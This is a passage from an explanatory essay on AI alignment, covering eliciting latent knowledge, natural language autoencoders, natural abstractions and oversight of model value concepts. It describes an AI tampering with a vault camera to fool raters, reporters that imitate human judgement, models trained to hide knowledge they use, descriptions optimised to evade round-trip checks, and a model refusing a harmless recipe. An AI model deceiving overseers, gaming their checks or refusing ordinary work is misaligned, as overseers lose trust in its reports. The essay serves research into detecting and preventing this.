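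Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the highest-rated plan. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks perfect. To predict that video, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its activity. The team therefore wants to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that reads this activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

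People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A "direct translator" converts the AI's representation into human concepts. For example, if the AI represents what is at every position in the building, the direct translator finds the position with the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

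The same could happen with fairness, as in the earlier example of a concept that tracks what people would call fair instead of what is fair. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any map between the AI's model and the human's may find the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the direct translator. Training could reward simple reporters, but if the AI's model of the world is enormous, imitating a person may be simpler than translating that model. Training could also penalise answers that are inconsistent across situations, but a bad reporter might be consistent in every way people can check. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, but a reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as random numbers to choose between stories that fit the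 video.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $o_A$ what the AI observes and $o_E$ what the human evaluator observes. The honest answer and the simulated one are

$$a_{\text{honest}}=\arg\max_y P_A(Y=y\mid o_A),\qquad a_{\text{sim}}=\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid o_E),$$

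where $P_A$ stands for the AI's beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any AI that earns the most reward under all conditions gives the simulated answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, unless something other than performance favours honesty. The theorems don't rule out methods that examine the network's internal activity. They also assume that the AI and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, so they leave out the case where the concepts themselves differ.

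ARC likewise kept to plain questions of fact, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and set aside borderline cases and the complexity of human values. Fairness is harder to check, because people can know all the facts and still disagree about what is fair.

### Progress since 2021

Researchers have made progress in cases where they know the right answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Mallen and Belrose in which probes recovered correct answers from models' activity even when the models' outputs were wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

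*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes work reasonably well on new kinds of question after limited training, but identifies questions that people can't verify as the main challenge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with oversight of varying quality and tells it the quality each time, in the hope that it will use its hidden knowledge when told that the oversight is ideal. Without an ideal overseer, nobody could directly confirm that the model does this.

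The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to explain how a network produces its behaviour and use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new conditions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the network's structure, without waiting for such a failure to appear in its outputs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who rejoined as executive director in 2026, estimates that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

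### What each check can catch

Until something like that works, researchers have to rely on more ordinary checks. Suppose a map makes one of three mistakes: it reverses every value, it translates the model's concept of equality as fairness, or it translates "looks fair to people" as fairness. The table shows when each check would reveal the mistake. The round-trip entries are for a map back that makes the same mistake in reverse.

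| Check | Every value reversed | Equality translated as fairness | "Looks fair" translated as fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out matched pairs | If they include values | If they distinguish the two | If the labels use hidden facts |
| Round trip | Never | Never | Never |
| Agreement between maps | If only one map is reversed | If only one map is wrong | If only one map is wrong |
| Steering | Usually | In cases where the two conflict | If testers know hidden facts |
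| Predicting new behaviour | Usually | In cases where the two conflict | If testers know hidden facts |
| Human raters | Usually | In cases where the two conflict | If raters know hidden facts |

Held-out pairs can show that a map has only memorised its examples, but they test the translation of values only if they include values that someone has matched correctly. A researcher who matched concepts by their labels will make the same mistake in the test pairs as in the pairs used to fit the map.

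Round trips miss any mistake that the return journey undoes, as in the earlier case of kindness and cruelty. Natural language autoencoders, a recent method for describing a model's activity in English, rely on this check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to turn a vector $h$ into text and another to turn the text back into a vector. The aim is to minimise

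$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2,$$

where AV writes the text and AR rebuilds the vector. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, and the descriptions were often useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, they led the team to faulty training data. But they also contained false details, such as naming a king who wasn't in the text, although his dynasty was.

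In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much such details matter to the round trip by changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions of a Qwen model's activity and checking whether the rebuilt vector got worse. The round trips scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a description can get the general subject right and the details wrong and still score almost as well. The difference between fairness and equality may be one of those details.

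*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that training compares each rebuilt vector only with the original, so it doesn't reward a description for ruling out rival explanations. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), successfully rebuilding a vector from its description shows that the text contains enough information to recreate the vector, but not that it describes what the vector does.

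The two networks can develop a private code. Dingeto built artificial stories in which he knew every fact. In all five standard training runs, the rebuilding network came to depend on false wording. A pair of networks could consistently use "mercy" for a model's concept of obedience, and every round trip would still succeed.

More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written, even as the rebuilt vectors kept improving. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of false claims by training on the whole range of vectors that could fit a description instead of a single vector.

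Independently fitted maps are good at exposing private codes. When Dingeto replaced the rebuilding network with one trained separately, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect. But the maps also have to be fitted to independent data, because two maps fitted to the same people's judgements could both learn "looks fair" rather than "is fair" and agree perfectly.

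Steering tests whether a translated concept affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit", replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and turned both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activity changed the rhyme about half the time. If a map had reversed every value, steering towards "kind" would make a model crueller, and testers would probably notice. A subtler mistake could go unnoticed, because a vector can produce the expected effect for the wrong reason, as some model stitches do.

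A better test is to predict the model's choices in new cases where the possible translations imply different choices. If the model's concept is equality, the model should favour equal pay even when one person did most of the work. Current tools don't seem to help much with this kind of prediction. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

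Testers can separate "fair" from "looks fair" only if they know something that the people judging fairness don't. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues considered having one person secretly tamper with the camera and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer careful enough to notice any trick a person could devise.

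Human raters can also miss errors when they see only the result of a round-trip translation. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), a native English speaker judged accuracy by reading sentences that had been translated from English into Kanuri and back. The speaker could notice a change in meaning, but not a mistake that the return translation had corrected. With values, raters can at least judge the cases directly, and they are the best authority on what they mean by "fair".

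### When 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a map translates 10,000 concepts, including 200 value terms, and gets 99 per cent right. If 50 of the 100 errors are among the value terms, a quarter of those terms are wrong, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the other 9,800 concepts.

Value terms could easily have a higher error rate than other concepts, because they lie close together and have few reliable matched examples. The overall figure would not show this. A random test of 100 concepts would include only two value terms on average, and about 60 per cent of such tests would include none of the 50 mistranslated value terms. A system that relied on ten randomly chosen value terms would have only about a 5 per cent chance of having all ten right.

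Researchers should report accuracy on values separately. Testing just 20 random value terms would almost certainly reveal an error, if someone knew the right translations.

The errors matter even more if a system searches for options that score highly on a mistranslated concept. Suppose a system scores the fairness of 1,000 plans for sharing out a company's bonuses. It scores 990 of them accurately, and the best of these gets 9 out of 10. The other ten secretly divert money to the managers but look perfectly fair, so they get 10. Choosing a plan at random would produce a dishonest one 1 per cent of the time, but choosing the plan with the highest score will always produce one, even though the system's concept is accurate for 99 per cent of the plans.

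Likewise, if the vault's reporter is a human simulator, a search for plans that it approves will favour tampering with the camera whenever that produces a better video than protecting the diamond. Failures too rare to find by random testing can also become much more likely when a model's inputs change, as Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation*.

Checks can also fail when descriptions are optimised to pass them. Dingeto used a program to edit false descriptions so that their round-trip score rose while they stayed false, and the edits removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for the false claims. A separate probe that read the model's activity could still detect the false claims if the model's training had kept the relevant facts easy to read, but otherwise it did no better than guessing. Researchers should therefore keep at least one check out of the optimisation and make sure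 that it can still read the facts it is supposed to check.

### People and models share a language

Checking a model's value concepts may seem easier than the Klingon problem, because people and language models share a language. A model learns the word "fair" from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers can give a person and a model the same cases and collect as many matched judgements as their budget allows. They can also prompt the model in English to explain how it uses a word and to rate its confidence. A commenter on Christiano's problem suggested that feedback on language pairs people do know, such as English and Chinese, might also train a model to express uncertainty when translating other languages.

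Some evidence supports this optimism. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a writer's native language from an essay. It was usually more accurate when it read English descriptions of its own activity than when it read the essay. The same was true when it guessed a blog author's age or a book's period. Translating its activity into English therefore revealed knowledge that the model couldn't report when asked. Christiano and colleagues also thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the AI has already worked out what is happening and only has to put it into words.

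Researchers can collect human judgements only on cases that people can judge. Even a million of these judgements would fit both "fair" and "looks fair to people". Researchers also can't train a model to imitate a person who understands the cases beyond human judgement, because there are no examples of such a person. Sharing a language with people may even make "looks fair to people" easier for a model to learn, since a model trained to predict human writing is already good at predicting what people would say.

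Shared words also help only with concepts that people have written about. A model may learn from human text exactly what people mean by "fair" and still choose between plans using a criterion it developed through trial and error. If no one has a word for that criterion, researchers have no matched examples to guide its translation.

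## What follows if some of a model's concepts have no human counterpart?

If a model chooses between plans using a concept that people lack, nobody can learn its aim by translating that concept into a human one. People also can't tell a model what they want using a concept it lacks. How likely these mismatches are depends on why people and models form the concepts they do.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

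The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that the way the world works makes some concepts more useful than others for any observer. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he notes that short summaries work surprisingly well. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but we need only its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Chaos soon makes the exact positions of balls bouncing around a box unpredictable, but the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the box stay the same, so any observer who wants to predict the balls' behaviour will end up using those quantities.

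The natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and the third is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. If all three are true, a superhuman AI would still think largely in terms that people could understand.

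One piece of evidence is that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had already picked out the things it might mean. But babies share a type of brain as well as a world, so AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself, is a more demanding test. Earlier studies found human-like concepts in it, but *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) also found signs of other concepts. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's own games varied along 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games along 7,857, although the two sets were about equally varied as inputs. The rules of chess seem to have led people and AlphaZero to some of the same concepts, but not all.

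### When a translation is guaranteed

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. It considers two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. A latent is something an observer infers rather than sees directly, such as the temperature of a gas.

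Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed box. The temperature Λ meets two conditions, at least approximately:

$$\text{mediation: } P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \text{redundancy: } H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0 .$$

Mediation means that once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about one region by studying the other. In the redundancy condition, H is the uncertainty that remains about the temperature, measured in bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). It is zero because we can work out the temperature from either region alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

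If Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob uses, as long as his also satisfies mediation. The temperature is information that both regions contain, and Bob's latent must include any information they share. No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

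The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits for Bob's latent, and either part of the world leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

Suppose a manager is equally likely to be impartial or biased. An impartial manager promotes the best candidate 90 per cent of the time, and a biased one 50 per cent. If X₁ and X₂ are single promotions, each leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty about whether the manager is impartial, so the bound is 1.7 bits. This is useless because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty before seeing any promotions. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of 100 promotions, the bound is below 0.0001 bits, so Bob's latent is almost certain to include the manager's impartiality. A character trait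 can therefore be a natural latent if it affects enough decisions.

But the theorem covers only the pattern in the decisions. Alice and Bob could agree perfectly about which managers promote the best candidate and still disagree about whether doing so is fairer than promoting whoever has waited longest.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction unless both latents are natural, in which case each determines the other. Bob's latent might combine the temperature with the position of one particular molecule. Alice's concept of temperature is then part of Bob's latent, but she can't work out the molecule's position from the temperature. Similarly, people might be able to find all their natural concepts in a model that also has concepts they can't express.

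The theory also requires Alice and Bob to agree already on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Even when a natural latent exists and these conditions hold, knowing that a translation exists is not enough to find it. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth says that the theory explains what information minds need to exchange, but much less about how they represent it. One commenter replied that Wentworth had tried to build a general theory from too few examples.

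*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) makes the related complaint that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and rarely discusses loyalty, friendship or goodness. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review, formalised some of the proofs but also criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to AI safety. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time.

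### If human concepts do not translate

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth also describes what he would expect if the hypothesis were false. He suggests that most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, stems from their different views of the hypothesis. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters.

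In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI, so nobody could give it human values. Instructions would also be unreliable, because the AI could not represent what the words meant. An AI told to protect humans might protect whatever fitted its own concept of "human" and replace people with something that needed fewer resources. Interpretability researchers would find only rough correlations that failed in new conditions. If people built very powerful AI in such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent chance of disaster reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right about the concepts.

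Current language models usually follow ordinary instructions, so the extreme case doesn't seem to describe them. Wentworth thinks the real worry is closer to a milder version, in which a translation exists but is long. Suppose training has to get 100 details of a concept right, with an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. It would get all 100 right only about 37 per cent of the time.

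Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of an electron, but that he expects bigger differences in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people call something easy to understand if it takes them little effort. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might sort problems by which of seven methods works on them, and have no general concept of easiness. He thinks human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, are both heavily reflective.

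One reader asked whether the same argument would apply to two people, since their brains differ as well. Another answered that human brains have much the same design, so people's concepts should differ less. Whether the argument applies then depends on the degree of difference, and nobody in the discussion could say how much would be too much.

Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether training can reliably make an AI pursue a chosen concept, even when a translation exists. Wentworth also doubts that ordinary training can do this. One of his hopes is to find a suitable concept inside the AI and connect it directly to the part that searches for plans.

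### Are values natural concepts?

Some people who accept the natural abstraction hypothesis for trees and gases reject it for values. Two societies can agree about every physical fact and still live by different moralities, so a mind that studied only the physical world would have no reason to settle on ours. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, says that any specific moral system, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but that this is more plausible for some of the things human values depend on. For example, many kinds of mind would need to keep track of whether an animal is injured.

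Honesty is a harder case, as readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* pointed out. One gave the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home. Hardly anyone would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that a far more capable AI might see people the same way. Another reader noted that "dishonest" already implies that the behaviour is bad, which would explain why people hesitate to call an ambush in war dishonest, though it is certainly deceptive.

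The opposing argument is that a model can't predict human writing without learning human value concepts. It has to predict that a betrayed friend will be angry, and that a child with the smaller slice of cake will complain. It is hard to think of simpler concepts that would predict so much of what people say. A commenter on Wentworth's comparison with Yudkowsky extended this argument to values that people profess but don't live up to. People use those values to describe themselves, so a model needs them to predict what people will say, much as a teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' mistakes.

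Each argument may hold for a different kind of AI. A model trained on human text can represent even a reflective concept as a fact about people, without applying the concept to itself. Nothing in AlphaZero's training required it to learn what people find fair.

The argument from prediction is no reason to expect a model to act on the values it represents. The same commenter agreed but thought having the concepts available would still help researchers.

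Oversight doesn't require an AI to share people's values. If minds naturally arrive at the same list of possible values, people could still understand an AI that ranked those values differently.

### When the concepts behind a value change

Even a correct translation may not settle what a value requires, because the human concept might not match anything real. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her.

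An AI that aimed only to make people believe their values were satisfied would be dangerous. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. They rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. To avoid this, it has to pursue what people care about rather than their impression of it. But what they care about is defined by concepts in their own model of the world. If the AI adopts that model, it also adopts the model's mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may lack some of the concepts.

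An AI can face the same problem when it improves its own model of the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology here is the set of things a model of the world contains). Its example is a machine that must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

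His solution is to map each state in the new model to the states it most resembles in the old one, then let it inherit their value. If $\varphi(t\mid s)$ is the share of new state $s$ that corresponds to old state $t$, and $U$ is how much the agent values a state, then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t \varphi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t) .$$

To find $\varphi$, de Blanc also fits a map in the other direction. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get something as close as possible to the new model's prediction. The same should hold with the models swapped, and the two models should also predict the same observations.

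In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best map from ten attempts, with its numbers rounded. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing at position 3 in the old corridor.

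| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old position | 1 | 2 | half 2, half 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old position 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected. The other goal becomes less definite, since the middle of the corridor now has half its value. The formula gives this result, but it is hard to say whether it is what the agent "really" wanted. The same would happen if someone who valued fairness learned to separate equality from proportionality. An equal but disproportionate split might count as half "fair" under the old concept, and the map could not show whether half was right.

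The agent's actions and observations stay the same when its model changes, so they serve as matched examples. But they can't determine how to map a ghost's mood if that mood never affects anything the agent sees or does, because a map that swaps happy and unhappy ghosts fits just as well. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model of the world. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their beliefs change. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may decide that she cared about the dead being remembered, but she would need to reflect on her values to decide this, even with a better map.

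### Learning a model's concepts

People may be able to learn a concept that a model has and they lack. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for directions associated with its planned sequences of moves. They kept a direction only if another AI could learn to use it and if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. For each concept, they picked chess positions in which it was important and gave them as puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters.

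The players first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

By these percentages, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Some of the ideas went against standard chess principles. In one position, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn that helped shelter its own king, and a grandmaster called this "not natural".

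The study is encouraging but small. The puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. Since every player saw AlphaZero's solutions, the improvement could also partly reflect practice or a general feel for its style. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that another AI struggled to learn, so the result doesn't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts.

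The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so they had at least considered its idea. That would be enough for overseeing a model's values, because an overseer needs to predict what the model will favour but doesn't have to agree with it. Teaching by example would be riskier with values than with chess, though. A stronger engine or the result of the game can expose a bad chess idea, but a person who has studied many of a model's moral verdicts might come to find them normal.

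Another response is to give the model's concept a new name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts in models. Researchers who call a feature "sentiment" are likely to forget that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

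They add the word to a language model's vocabulary and collect pairs of answers, one that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding $E_w$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(x,y_c,y_r)\big],$$

where $x$ is a request that contains the word, $y_c$ is the answer to favour, $y_r$ is the answer to avoid, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model prefers $y_c$. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

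Two of three experiments used new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. One word helped it write answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally chose 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. The second word raised that chance substantially.

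The remaining experiment went from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the team trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When the word replaced "good" in requests for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 on average. Adding "not" lowered the average to 3.2. When someone used the new word to ask for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, as if the recipe might be dangerous. The team had noticed that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word had captured something about how Gemma scores answers that people might not guess from the English word "good".

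However, people still have to work out the concept behind a new word from examples, and a few examples can fit many explanations. Hewitt and colleagues judge a new word by whether it lets people and models communicate something useful, but even a partly misunderstood word could do that. Hewitt's later article, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, suggests using the model's own grasp of language to explore what such words mean.

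One objection to coining new words is that people can describe an unfamiliar concept in a sentence or a paragraph of existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that it would be awkward to discuss architecture without the word "house". Natural language autoencoders already produce such descriptions of a model's activity, but the descriptions can be convincing and still wrong in the details. A new word is less likely to make people think they already understand the concept, while a description gives them something to test. Researchers could use both and check whether they lead to the same predictions about the model.

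Sunayana Rane and colleagues propose aligning concepts between people and AI systems before trying to align values. Suppose a shopper always buys an expensive brand of painkiller because she has never heard of generic drugs. A system that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes the brand. One that does can infer that she only wants the pain to stop. People can make the same mistake about a model if they explain its choices with concepts it doesn't use. But aligning concepts requires finding them first, and people won't think to discuss a concept they don't suspect the model has.

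### What overseers would lose

The consequences for oversight depend on whether people know that a concept is missing. Take the earlier example of a model that ranks its options by fairness, loyalty and a third concept, with weights of 1, 1 and 4. Suppose it is choosing between two plans:

| | Points from fairness | Points from loyalty | Points from the third concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
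| Plan A | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Plan B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The model chooses plan A. If a map correctly translates the third concept as "speed", the overseers can see that the model gave up some fairness and loyalty to finish sooner, and they can decide whether they agree. They may still decide badly or be unable to change the model's choice, but they will understand the reasons for it.

If the third concept has no human counterpart and the overseers know this, they understand only part of the model's evaluation, but they know which part is missing. They can see that 8 of plan A's 10 points come from something they don't understand, and that plan B is better on everything they do understand. They could insist on plan B, allow plan A only where mistakes would do little harm, or try to learn the concept, as the grandmasters did. If they reject plan A, they might be rejecting the better plan, just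 as people who accepted only the chess moves they already understood would have rejected some of AlphaZero's best ideas.

To know the size of the gap, overseers need to measure how much of the model's choice the translated concepts leave unexplained, not just list those concepts. Measuring this means finding what the model uses to rank its options, or at least predicting its choices in new cases and counting the failures.

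The worst case is a mistranslation that nobody notices. Suppose the map wrongly labels the third concept "safety". Plan A then looks very safe, and the overseers approve it. No translation would have been better, because the overseers would have been suspicious of the 8 unexplained points.

If a map always returns the nearest human concept, it will mistranslate concepts that have no human counterpart, and the error may go unnoticed. Overseers should therefore use methods that can decline to translate, as Mikolov and colleagues did when a word's translation was doubtful, even though these methods translate fewer concepts. For value concepts, a missing translation that prompts someone to investigate is more useful than a familiar word that may be wrong.

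Translations can also go out of date, because a model that keeps learning may refine or replace the concept behind a label. Overseers would then need to recheck even previously correct translations after each round of training.
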